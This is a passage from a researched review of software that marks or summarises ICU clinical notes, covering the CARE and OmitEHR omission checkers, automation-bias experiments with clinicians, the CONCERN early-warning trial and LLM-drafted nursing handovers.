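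The guarantee applies to errors as labelled by GPT-5, which is probably its most important gap. Two clinicians checked 46 documents. On the MIMIC hospital-course notes, CARE failed to detect 9.9% of missing facts by one clinician's labels and 9.7% by the other's, well within the limit. On conversations between doctors and patients, the figures were 6.7% and 21.0%, so CARE stayed within the limit by one clinician's labels but not by the other's. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini also come from the same family and may miss the same errors. In 19 cases from these conversations, a clinician marked a sentence as unsupported and GPT-5 did not. GPT-5-mini gave the sentence a perfect score for support in seven of those cases. A hospital could avoid this problem by using clinicians' labels for calibration.

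### Does marking 62% of the text save any reading?

CARE stayed within its 15% limits on average in all five of Bedi and colleagues' main datasets. The four clinical ones gave these results:

| Source text | Summary sentences flagged | Unsupported claims caught | Source sentences flagged | Missing facts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 13.7% | 87.5% | 15 of 52 (29.3%) | 88.7% |
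| Radiology findings (MIMIC) | 24.4% | 82.9% | 2 of 8 (26.4%) | 90.4% |
| Hospital-course notes (MIMIC) | 13.5% | 85.7% | 71 of 115 (62.0%) | 89.5% |
| All notes from a stay (private records) | 22.6% | 94.9% | 236 of 359 (65.7%) | 90.9% |

Checking the red flags is practical, since a reader would need to check two or three of the about 17 sentences in a MIMIC summary. The blue flags are less practical because they cover 62% of the source text, nearly the same share as Dehkordi and colleagues' vocabulary marks.

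This saves reading only for a doctor who would otherwise have checked the summary against the entire source. That doctor can skip 44 of the 115 sentences, but the skipped sentences contain about a tenth of the missing facts. Someone who would have read only the summary now has 71 more sentences to read, four times the length of the summary. In the 16 MIMIC documents that clinicians checked, GPT-5 found about 17 missing facts per document. If that is typical, only about one in five of the 71 blue-flagged sentences contains a missing fact.

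ICU notes would probably be worse. The MIMIC source text is a discharge note without its hospital-course section, so someone has already condensed the daily notes. The private records are a better guide because they contain all the notes from each stay, and CARE flagged 236 sentences per patient in them. About a fifth of these repeated something already flagged, so hiding duplicates would help a little.

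A hospital could also accept a higher risk. With no guarantee and with thresholds chosen for the best balance of precision and recall, the software flagged only 26% of the MIMIC text but caught only 59% of the missing facts. Calibration can't fix the underlying problem, which is that GPT-5-mini's scores don't separate missing facts from other text well enough.

### What reviewers did with the flags

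Bedi and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which three clinicians reviewed 75 summaries, 37 with flags and 38 without. For each summary, the clinicians highlighted important source sentences that were missing and then edited the summary.

Without flags, clinicians found 50.4% of the missing facts. With flags, the reported figure was 79.0%, but this counts every missing fact that either the clinician highlighted or the software flagged. A flagged fact counts even if the clinician ignored the flag, so software that flagged the entire source would score 100%. Reviews took no longer with flags (11.3 minutes) than without (11.4 minutes).

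The clinicians' own highlights, a better guide to whether the flags helped, covered 60.3% of the missing facts (p = 0.08). All three clinicians improved, though one only from 70% to 71%. The gain is plausible, but with three readers it could easily be chance. It also may not have carried over to the finished summaries. In a GPT-5 check of 70 summaries, editing had reduced the share of missing facts by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. Clinicians corrected unsupported claims about as often whether or not the software had flagged them.

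The three clinicians co-wrote the paper. They used an earlier version of CARE, and the final version doesn't reproduce its flags. Bedi and colleagues rightly call the experiment preliminary.

### A shorter list of missing facts

In November 2026, Lin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on CARE, published a way to produce fewer and better flags. Their system, OmitEHR, learns what is important from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models came into wide use. It was trained on 3,500 admissions to predict which source sentences a clinician's summary would reflect. For a new patient, it picks the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and a language model checks whether the generated summary covers them. Checking a summary takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents.

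Two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician considered 56.4% of the suggestions to be important missing facts, compared with 33.2% for a system in which GPT-5-mini judged importance. Both clinicians agreed on 28.4% of OmitEHR's suggestions and 6.8% of the other system's. Staff can fit ten suggestions, of which at least one reviewer would find five or six important, into a working day far more easily than 71 blue flags. But OmitEHR offers no guarantee, and nobody has measured how many missing facts it overlooks.

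OmitEHR found at least one missing fact that both clinicians confirmed in 24 of the 25 summaries. Physicians in the Stanford pilot, which used the same model, reported missing facts in only a quarter of summaries. The tasks differed, and the reviewers of OmitEHR saw a short explanation with each suggestion, which may have made it more convincing. They were also shown no decoy suggestions to test how readily they agreed. Even so, the gap suggests that physicians at work overlook many of the facts a summary leaves out.

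OmitEHR's training data came from internal medicine, so an ICU would need a model trained on its own summaries. Like LEMR, OmitEHR also learns clinicians' shared blind spots, so it is unlikely to flag the kinds of facts they habitually leave out of their summaries.

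## Automation bias: following wrong marks and overlooking unmarked text

All the software described so far leaves some important text unmarked and marks some text that is useless or out of date. A missed line does little harm if the doctor reads the whole note anyway, but a doctor who has come to rely on the marks may never see it. Psychologists call this reliance automation bias, a tendency to give automated output more weight than it deserves and to check other information less.

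### Commission and omission errors

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. According to *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because imperfect automated guidance made people complacent and impaired their decisions. Psychologists studied the effect in laboratories by having students monitor simulated flights with a computer that sometimes gave wrong advice. Mosier and colleagues defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software). The term covers commission errors, in which a person follows wrong automated output, and omission errors, in which a person overlooks something because the software did not flag it.

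Suppose that ICU software marks "continue heparin" in a progress note, but the author copied this plan from the day before and the patient has since started to bleed. If a resident orders another dose of this anticlotting drug because the line stands out, that is a commission error. If the software leaves a nurse's line from the first night, "rash and wheeze after ceftriaxone", unmarked, and a doctor who skims only the marked text prescribes ceftriaxone again, that is an omission error. Omission errors are harder to trace because the software displayed nothing false.

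Commission errors happen in real care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. Readers of marked notes can easily take unmarked passages to be unimportant, even though the software never labels them that way.

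### Trust, anchoring, alarm fatigue and loss of skill

Relying on software is often sensible. LUMS (Lahore University of Management Sciences, in Pakistan) reports a randomised trial with 58 physicians. Those who used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those who used conventional resources. A physician who follows advice of that quality will sometimes follow a wrong answer but still do better overall than one who ignores it. Reliance becomes a bias when the physician follows the software more than its record justifies, or stops making checks that would take seconds.

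Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first idea one meets, whatever its source. If the emergency department writes "pneumonia" and the ICU team takes two days to consider a clot in the lung, the team has anchored even though no software was involved. A software highlight on "pneumonia" could make this worse, and it would then be hard to tell anchoring from automation bias. To separate the two, researchers would have to give the same wrong suggestion to two groups and tell only one group that it came from a computer.

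Alarm fatigue has the opposite effect, because staff stop responding to true alarms after many false ones. Something similar happened with software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays). *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. A nurse can have both alarm fatigue and automation bias, ignoring most marks because they are useless but still assuming that unmarked text is safe.

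Automation bias can affect a reader on the first day of using the software, whereas loss of skill develops over a longer period and becomes obvious when the software is unavailable. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes people who have to take over from an automated system when their skills have weakened and they have little awareness of what it was doing.

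### How much can marks miss before they do harm?

A simple model shows when omission errors cancel out the benefit of marks. Its inputs are assumptions, not measurements. Suppose that readers catch 75% of the important facts in a patient's notes without software, and 95% of the facts that the software marks. Let c be the share of important facts with a mark, and u the share of unmarked facts that readers still catch. Readers break even when

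$$0.95\,c+u\,(1-c)=0.75$$

King and colleagues' two recall figures for LEMR make useful test values for c: 0.77 for the kinds of item that had a model, and 0.43 for everything the physicians wanted. For 100 important facts, the model gives:

| Facts marked | Marked facts caught | Still needed to reach 75 | Unmarked facts | Share of unmarked facts readers must catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 73.15 | 1.85 | 23 | 8% |
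| 43 | 40.85 | 34.15 | 57 | 60% |

With 77 facts marked, readers could skip nearly all the unmarked text and still catch as many facts as they did without marks. With 43 marked, they catch fewer facts overall if they find less than 60% of the unmarked ones. If more than 79% of the facts are marked (0.75 divided by 0.95), marks cannot lower the total caught, even when readers skip all the unmarked text.

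The model overstates the software's benefit because it assumes that, without help, readers would have caught marked and unmarked facts equally often. Software like LEMR mostly marks what physicians look for anyway. Suppose that, without software, readers would have caught 90% of the 43 facts that now have marks. To reach 75% overall, they must have caught about 64% of the other 57. The break-even point is still 60%, so the benefit disappears if the share of unmarked facts they catch falls by only four points.

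The model also counts every fact equally, so a reader who found three more creatinine values and one fewer drug reaction would appear to have improved. It leaves out commission errors and reading time.

The assumed 75% may be too high. In *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues*, Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues (2014) gave 116 trainees in an Oregon ICU ten minutes with a simulated patient record containing 14 safety issues, such as an antibiotic dose that was wrong for the patient's kidney function. On average, the trainees recognised about 39% of the issues. If readers catch 39 of 100 facts without marks, marking 43 of them would raise the total slightly, to 41, even if readers caught only 95% of the marked facts and none of the others. But trainees who miss this much might catch fewer than 95% of marked facts, since they have to understand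 why a marked dose is wrong. The issues were also spread over the whole record, including charts and drug lists, so the figure for notes alone could be quite different.

### What happens when the software stays silent

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured all three quantities assumed in the model, though for drug alerts instead of marks. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list of drugs to prescribe included one that was clearly unsafe. The system gave no alerts for three of the patients and correct alerts for another three. For the remaining three, it gave no alert about the unsafe drug but raised one about a safe drug.

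Without alerts, students missed 49% of the unsafe drugs, compared with 8% with correct alerts. When the software failed to flag the unsafe drug, they missed 78%. False alerts also caused students to leave out the safe drug, a commission error, in 64% of cases, compared with 7% without alerts. Lyell and colleagues had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference on the same system.

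The students caught 51% of errors unaided, 92% with an alert and 22% when the software gave no alert. Under the model, software would have to alert them to about 41% of the unsafe drugs for them to do as well as they did unaided. At LEMR's overall coverage of 43%, they would catch 52%, practically the same as without software. At 77% coverage, they would catch 76%.

This comparison is rough. The students had little experience, and the false alert may have distracted them from the unsafe drug. People also expect an alert system to check every prescription, so a missing alert reassures them more than a missing highlight would. Still, the break-even point based on these measured values is uncomfortably close to the coverage that LEMR achieved.

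Neither an interruption nor a longer list of drugs changed the students' error rates much. This is surprising, because *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to catch a machine's errors when they are doing several tasks at once at the end of a shift. But a single interruption in an otherwise quiet experiment is much less demanding than a night in intensive care.

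The closest test of missing marks comes from breast screening. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) showed 20 professional film readers 60 sets of mammograms with the CAD software's marks. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the researchers deliberately included 20 whose cancers the software had missed, either by marking nothing or by marking the wrong place. The readers recognised so few cancers that the researchers repeated the test with 19 other readers and no marks.

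Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Among the others, readers with the software recalled 33% of the women whose cancers had no marks, compared with 54% for readers without it. Where the marks were in the wrong place, the figures were 55% and 67%. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second test only after seeing the first result. But both groups had similar experience and saw the same films, and the 21-point gap for unmarked cancers is unlikely to be due to chance.

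Readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks. Alberdi and colleagues also suspect that some readers noticed an abnormality but decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. This would be a serious problem in notes, where a doctor might read "rash and wheeze after ceftriaxone", see no mark and conclude that someone had already dealt with it.

Alberdi and colleagues point out that this behaviour could be rational. The software placed about two marks on the average case, so a case with no marks was more likely to be normal. The readers knew the software from an earlier trial, in which it had missed about 30% of cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two-thirds. Only ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire about it, and four of those ten thought the software had missed the same proportion as before. ICU staff could be just as slow to notice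 that software has become worse after a change of note template.

Software that marks most of a text, as CARE did, could also easily lead readers to treat the rest as cleared.

Incomplete marks can still help on balance. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software marked the site of only 16 of 31 cancers, but 19 radiologists identified cancer in 42% of their readings of these cases with marks and 32% without. The marks also led to more false alarms, with the radiologists recalling 24% of healthy women instead of 17%. All these cancers had been missed at an earlier screening, so the radiologists had a lot of room to improve. Alberdi and colleagues' test set was instead weighted heavily against the software, because they had filled it with cases on which the software failed.

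### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each diagnosed six fictional patients in 75 minutes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or conventional resources. The researchers gave one group the recommendations unchanged and put errors into three of the six for the other group. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations.

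Physicians given unchanged advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice, a raw difference of 11.6 points. The paper's headline figure is a statistically adjusted difference of 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval (8.3 to 19.7) that includes the raw difference. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, a raw difference of 14.4 points and an adjusted difference of 18.3.

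These figures are averages over six patients, but the advice was flawed for only three. If the physicians did equally well on the other three, the adjusted loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the trial shows the effect of false information in general. The objection is fair, because no group got the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. There was also no group without advice, so some of the 14 points may reflect how much correct advice helped the other group. For the same reason, we can't tell whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. The errors matter to a hospital whatever their cause, but the cause affects the remedy. If physicians believe any confident falsehood, warning them about computers will do little, and the hospital should concentrate on making the software more accurate.

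Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a situation closer to that of a reader with marked text. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks on skin disease, answers a question and displays the passages it relied on. In the study with physicians, its answers came from Llama 4 Scout, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers. In a separate step, the model highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage without seeing which answer it had chosen, so it could not choose them to favour that answer.

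Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 correct ones with wrong ones.

The following table covers the decisions in which either CORA or the physician was right at first, but not both:

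| Starting point | What the physician should do | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong | Switch to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right | Keep own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues conclude that a source on the right topic can make a wrong answer look well founded, even if it lacks the evidence to settle the question.

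Some of this deference was reasonable, though. CORA was right in 121 (84%) of the 144 decisions in the column for apparent support. A physician who disagreed with CORA, found a supporting passage and knew nothing else would usually have been right to switch. Physicians gained 93 correct answers by switching and lost 15. But they could not tell from the passages which were the 23 cases where they should have kept their own answer.

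The 35% figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues used the physicians' ratings to separate good passages from bad ones, rather than assigning them at random. The physicians gave these ratings after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have rated the passage more generously. And since everyone saw highlighted sentences, the study can't establish whether highlighting made the problem better or worse.

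### Unsafe advice in a simulated ICU

ICU physicians did much better in a British experiment where the bad advice was obviously dangerous. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a simulated ICU room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made the recommendation unsafe for two of the six patients.

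Physicians were asked whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but this includes cases in which the physician had asked for a senior opinion. A senior opinion would probably have prevented the error, but physicians asked for one in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation, so the software's mistake did not prompt all of these requests.

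These results are encouraging but probably too favourable, because the unsafe doses were extreme and the physicians were under no time pressure. Festor and colleagues had also told the physicians that nobody had tested the system on live patients, and asked them directly about stopping each recommendation. Physicians on an ordinary shift get no such prompt. A missing highlight is also much harder to notice than a dangerous dose on a large screen.

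The recommendations came with four kinds of explanation, such as a list of the data that had influenced them most. A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), analysed the eye movements of 19 of the physicians. The physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (an average of 962 fixations, compared with 704), but almost all of the extra looks went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a group. Physicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness were unrelated to how much they looked at it. They also did not go back to the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice, which they would be expected to do if they were checking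 why it was wrong.

An older and larger study, published in JAMA in 2023, had already raised doubts about explanations. In this online experiment, 457 US hospital clinicians judged the causes of patients' breathing failure. Their accuracy was 73.0% without software. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if the software also displayed an explanation on the chest X-ray. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations showed that the biased model was using irrelevant information, but clinicians still followed the model, according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data*.

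Later evidence from medical images is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction. Adding a map of the pixels behind the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. Word colours like those of ISeeU2 are easier to read than pixel maps, so they might help more, but it is not safe to assume that they protect staff from a wrong prediction.

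### What carries over to marks on notes

Most of these experiments tested advice in the form of a diagnosis, a dose or a drug warning. Highlighting "continue heparin" prompts the doctor to read those words, not to give heparin, and the surrounding sentences may show that the plan is old. Commission errors should therefore be less common with highlights than with advice, at least among readers who look at the context.

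Highlighting may still lead doctors to overlook unmarked text. Mammogram marks, like highlights, direct attention without giving a diagnosis, and film readers still missed more of the unmarked cancers. Notes are harder to search in one respect, because a film reader checks every image for signs of one disease, while a doctor reading a note often doesn't know what kind of fact to look for. But notes also repeat information, so a doctor who skips an unmarked line may find the same fact elsewhere.

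No published experiment appears to have planted errors in the marks on ICU notes and counted what staff miss, but researchers have tested parts of this design separately. Stephenson and colleagues planted safety issues in a simulated ICU record but added no marks. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, planted wrong marks, but on mammograms. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the reasons given for a computer's insulin doses in ten cases without telling the clinicians. The size of the effect in an ICU is therefore a guess, although its direction is fairly clear.

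### Reading before the marks appear

The most obvious remedy is to show staff the marks only after they have read the notes. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* says the US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to interpret digital mammograms before they see the marks, and forbids them to dismiss a finding because the software left it unmarked. Kunar and Watson cite an earlier experiment by Kunar in which people missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared after a first look than when they were there from the start.

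Alberdi and colleagues' readers were also told to look at the films first, but nothing forced them to. Software can enforce this order by withholding the marks at first. That prevents people from skipping the search, but it can't prevent them from changing their minds afterwards. CORA's physicians had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, and they still gave up correct answers when a passage seemed to contradict them.

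Reading everything and then checking the marks also takes longer than before, and the trainees whom Coleman and colleagues observed had about three minutes per patient. In that situation, marks work better as a final check on what the reader has missed than as a way to read faster. Everett, Bunning and colleagues designed a similar system for diagnosis and tested it with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the model assess the case separately, and the model then writes a comparison of the two assessments. A version for notes could ask the resident to list the main problems and then mark only the passages that the list doesn't cover.

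### Keeping unmarked text visible

Software should leave the unmarked text on the screen, since physicians who saw only LEMR's selection left things of major importance out of some of their presentations. But people may not check text just because they can see it. The film readers made errors with the entire image in front of them, as did the students, who could open the drug reference whenever they liked. A unit that keeps the full note on screen removes one cause of omission errors but should still expect staff to skip grey text between coloured lines.

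### Showing uncertainty

Software could also show users how far to trust it. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a registered randomised trial of this idea, which began in January 2026 with a planned enrolment of 50 physicians. According to Syfrah, the physicians evaluate six fictional patients with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, some of which are wrong. Only one group also receives two nudges: information about the model's usual accuracy, and a colour for each case that shows how confident to be in the recommendation.

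Because both groups get advice from the same model, the trial is a better test of a remedy than a comparison of correct with incorrect advice. But it can't separate the effects of the two nudges, which may work quite differently. General accuracy figures could make physicians more cautious about all advice, including good advice. A colour for each case could help them distinguish good advice from bad, but only if the colour is usually a warning when the model is wrong. Confidence scores can fail in exactly those cases, as GPT-5-mini's support scores sometimes did in CARE's tests.

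Confidence colours don't help staff find facts the software has overlooked, because only marked text gets a colour. The most useful information for avoiding omission errors would be the software's overall recall, stated in plain words such as "These marks cover about four in ten of the facts that doctors look for." Whether staff would read more carefully after seeing this is unknown.

### Warnings and training

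Kunar and Watson tested warnings on people with no medical training, who learned to find cancers on mammograms marked with red boxes that were sometimes in the wrong place. Telling them that the boxes could cause them to miss a cancer made no difference. In the next experiment, one group read that the boxes were often incorrect and should be ignored, while another read that they were accurate and should be used. When a box was in the wrong place, the warned group missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. It did as well as the other group when the box was right.

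The evidence for this benefit is thin. Each group had 20 people, and the p-values were 0.04 and 0.03. No group received neutral instructions, so the encouragement may have done harm rather than the warning doing good. When only 10% of the images contained a cancer, the warning reduced false alarms but not missed cancers. That version is more like an ICU, where most lines in a note don't change treatment. It would also be impractical for a hospital to install highlighting software and then tell staff to ignore it.

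General education about AI also seems insufficient. The physicians in Pakistan had received 20 hours of it, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced this effect. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot course for second-year medical students and acknowledges that research on such teaching is limited.

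Practice in finding information in the record has somewhat better support. After each session in the simulated ICU record, Stephenson and colleagues showed the trainees what they had missed and where to find it. Twenty-five trainees returned at least a week later for a different patient, and their average score rose from about 40% to 63%. Recognition of wrong antibiotic doses rose from 21% to 48%. Nobody repeated the test without the teaching, so some of the gain may have come from knowing what to expect. However, the returning trainees also outscored fellows taking the test for the first time, who averaged 49%. A unit that introduces marks could run the same exercise with the software switched on and some important facts left unmarked, so that staff experience its omissions before a patient is at risk.

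## Triage, handover and alerts: effects on the work of the unit

In most experiments on automation bias, one clinician works with one record. On a working unit, notes pass between shifts and professions, and staff must decide which patient to see first. Software that does well in a test can still fail on the unit because its output comes too late or changes what people write.

### Marking a passage and ranking a patient

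Triage software ranks patients by urgency, and a wrong rank can delay a patient's care, whereas a wrong mark in a note misdirects its reader. If a doctor spends ten minutes with each of 20 patients and follows the software's order, a patient ranked 15th instead of second waits 130 minutes longer. The doctor is also less likely to notice a wrong rank than a wrong mark, because the evidence against the rank is in notes that nobody has opened yet.

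Notes seem more useful for finding patients who are getting worse now than for predicting deaths weeks ahead. *From Sentiment to Signal* cites a hospital-wide model for detecting sepsis that took 73% of its predictors from free text. The model reached an AUROC of 0.95 and produced 39.6% fewer false alarms than the best rule-based method. On general wards, adding nurses' stated worry to a score based on vital signs increased the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91.

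The same review proposes looking for patients whose notes and measurements disagree. One model would use only the notes to estimate the probability of a serious event, such as cardiac arrest, in the next 6 or 12 hours. Another would estimate it from the measurements. The score is

$$D=\operatorname{logit}(S_{\text{phys}})-\operatorname{logit}(S_{\text{narr}}),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

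where S_phys is the estimate from measurements and S_narr the estimate from notes. If the measurements suggest a risk of 30% and the notes 10%, D is −0.85 − (−2.20) = 1.35. A positive score means that the patient looks sicker on the monitors than in the notes, and a negative one that staff wrote down a concern the monitors don't show. The logit gives a gap between 2% and 10% more weight than one between 50% and 58%.

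A high score could mean that the team has missed a deterioration, or that they have dealt with it but not yet written it down. It could also result from a copied old note, a faulty sensor or a model error. The review therefore proposes that staff treat the score as a reason to look again. Clinicians would first have to review real cases to find out how often each explanation applies.

### The CONCERN trial

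The best evidence for triage from nursing records comes from CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses), an early-warning system for hospital patients. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on them more often, and these checks add entries to the record. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes the version that preceded the trial. That version had 30 inputs for events such as vital-sign measurements, comments and withheld drugs, each split into usual and unusual times. These inputs counted entries and ignored their values, so a normal blood pressure at 3:00 counted as much as a low one. Four more inputs recorded time, and 21 came from the content of nursing notes, such as chest pain, an abnormal mental state or "general concern".

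CONCERN uses the text of notes as well as when and how often staff document, according to the trial protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021). The trial tested the complete score, so it can't show how much the text contributed. It also didn't test marks inside notes. Staff saw a red, yellow or green icon beside each patient's name and could click on it for the reasons and a 72-hour trend.

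The researchers randomised whole units, because clinicians who moved between patients could have carried the software's influence to the control group. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial covered 74 units in two health systems and about 60,000 admissions. The protocol had planned for 86 units, including intensive care, and excluded patients in hospice or palliative care. The outcomes below combine that summary with Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*:

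| Outcome | Units with CONCERN compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.55% compared with 0.95% |
| Length of stay | More than half a day shorter |
| Risk of sepsis | 7.5% lower |
| Transfer to an ICU | About 25% more likely |

The difference in death rates is 0.4 percentage points, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. AMIA reports a 35.6% reduction in the risk of death. The reduction calculated from the raw percentages is 42%, so AMIA's figure presumably includes a statistical adjustment.

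The protocol listed unanticipated ICU transfers among the bad outcomes that CONCERN should reduce, but they rose. Since deaths fell, staff probably moved patients before they collapsed, though this interpretation was made after the result. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher who was not an author of the trial, favours it in UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*. Unnecessary transfers take up ICU beds, however, and Gleason also asks whether every early rescue was necessary.

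Columbia also stated that CONCERN detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods. This matches Rossetti and colleagues' earlier analysis of past records, in which a red score indicated about the same likelihood of an event 48 hours later as a high score on two standard systems did 6 hours later. This 42-hour gap compares the scores on average, so it doesn't mean that staff had 42 hours' notice of each deterioration.

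Fewer than 1% of the trial's usual-care patients died, compared with about 10% of the ICU patients in the ISeeU2 study, so most patients in the trial can't have been critically ill. An extra measurement in the middle of the night is informative on a ward where patients are normally left to sleep, but it probably means much less in an ICU, where staff check everyone through the night. The trial is strong evidence that nursing records can help direct attention to the right patients, but weak evidence for highlighting sentences in ICU notes.

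### One mark over a day

Suppose an ICU nurse finds a patient newly confused at 3:00 and turns up the oxygen. The night is busy, so the nurse doesn't write "more confused, oxygen up twice" until 5:50. The software marks the sentence immediately, but the resident had already read the patient's notes at 5:40. Gleason points out that nurses may document later when a shift gets busier, as it can with sicker patients, so the most important marks may arrive last.

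On rounds at 8:00, the nurse tells the team about the confusion. They stop a sedative, and by noon the patient is thinking clearly. The sentence still describes the night accurately, but the highlight now marks a problem that has resolved. At 15:00, the patient moves to a general ward. On the general medical service that Payne and colleagues studied, physicians signed 29% of progress notes after 16:00 and some as late as 22:00. If the ICU resident's note is equally late, the ward doctor will see the highlighted confusion and nothing about the recovery, and may order a brain scan.

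At the evening handover, the ward nurse could pass on the same highlight as if it were current. The next morning, a doctor may copy the sentence into a new progress note, where software that treats each note separately will mark it again. Grattan and colleagues found a note containing "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-rays in the previous 24 hours. About one in nine of the errors they found in copied text was a statement that was no longer true. Such statements were somewhat more common in notes with more copied text and in patients who had been in the ICU longer.

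Copying can also make one person's suspicion look like agreement. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, 45.9% of duplicate text came from a note by a different author. "Possible sepsis" might appear in four notes by three authors although only one doctor suspected it. A model that counts mentions would count it four times, and a reader could mistake the notes for three independent opinions.

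Software could reduce both problems by finding the first appearance of a sentence and displaying its date and author beside every later copy. It shouldn't hide the copies, since a repeated line about a penicillin allergy is still true and important.

### Handover summaries and the time spent checking them

Hospitals have also started to use generated text for handover. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports on three hospitals in Taiwan that introduced drafts by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the month before, nurses spent an average of 3.5 to 4.3 minutes on each patient's handover document, depending on the hospital and shift. In the three months after, they spent 1.2 to 2.5 minutes, including checking and correcting the draft. The adjusted saving was 63 seconds per patient, or about six minutes for a nurse with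 six patients.

Chen and colleagues estimate a total saving of 474 to 981 hours a month, but they multiplied the time saved per handover by the number of patients, and each patient needs several handovers. Saving 63 seconds on each of the roughly 107,000 handover documents in October would come to almost 1,900 hours. Their separate figures for drafting and checking are less reliable. The model's time is about 15% of the nurse's in every hospital, shift and month, which suggests that these figures were calculated with a formula rather than measured.

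Nurses changed between 51% and 86% of the drafts, so checking them took work. They may have found nothing wrong with the others, or confirmed some without looking closely. The study did not measure whether the finished handovers were correct. The drafts also used fixed time windows, such as 48 hours for operations and 24 hours for scans, so the surgical section would leave out an operation from three days earlier even if the next nurse needed to know about it.

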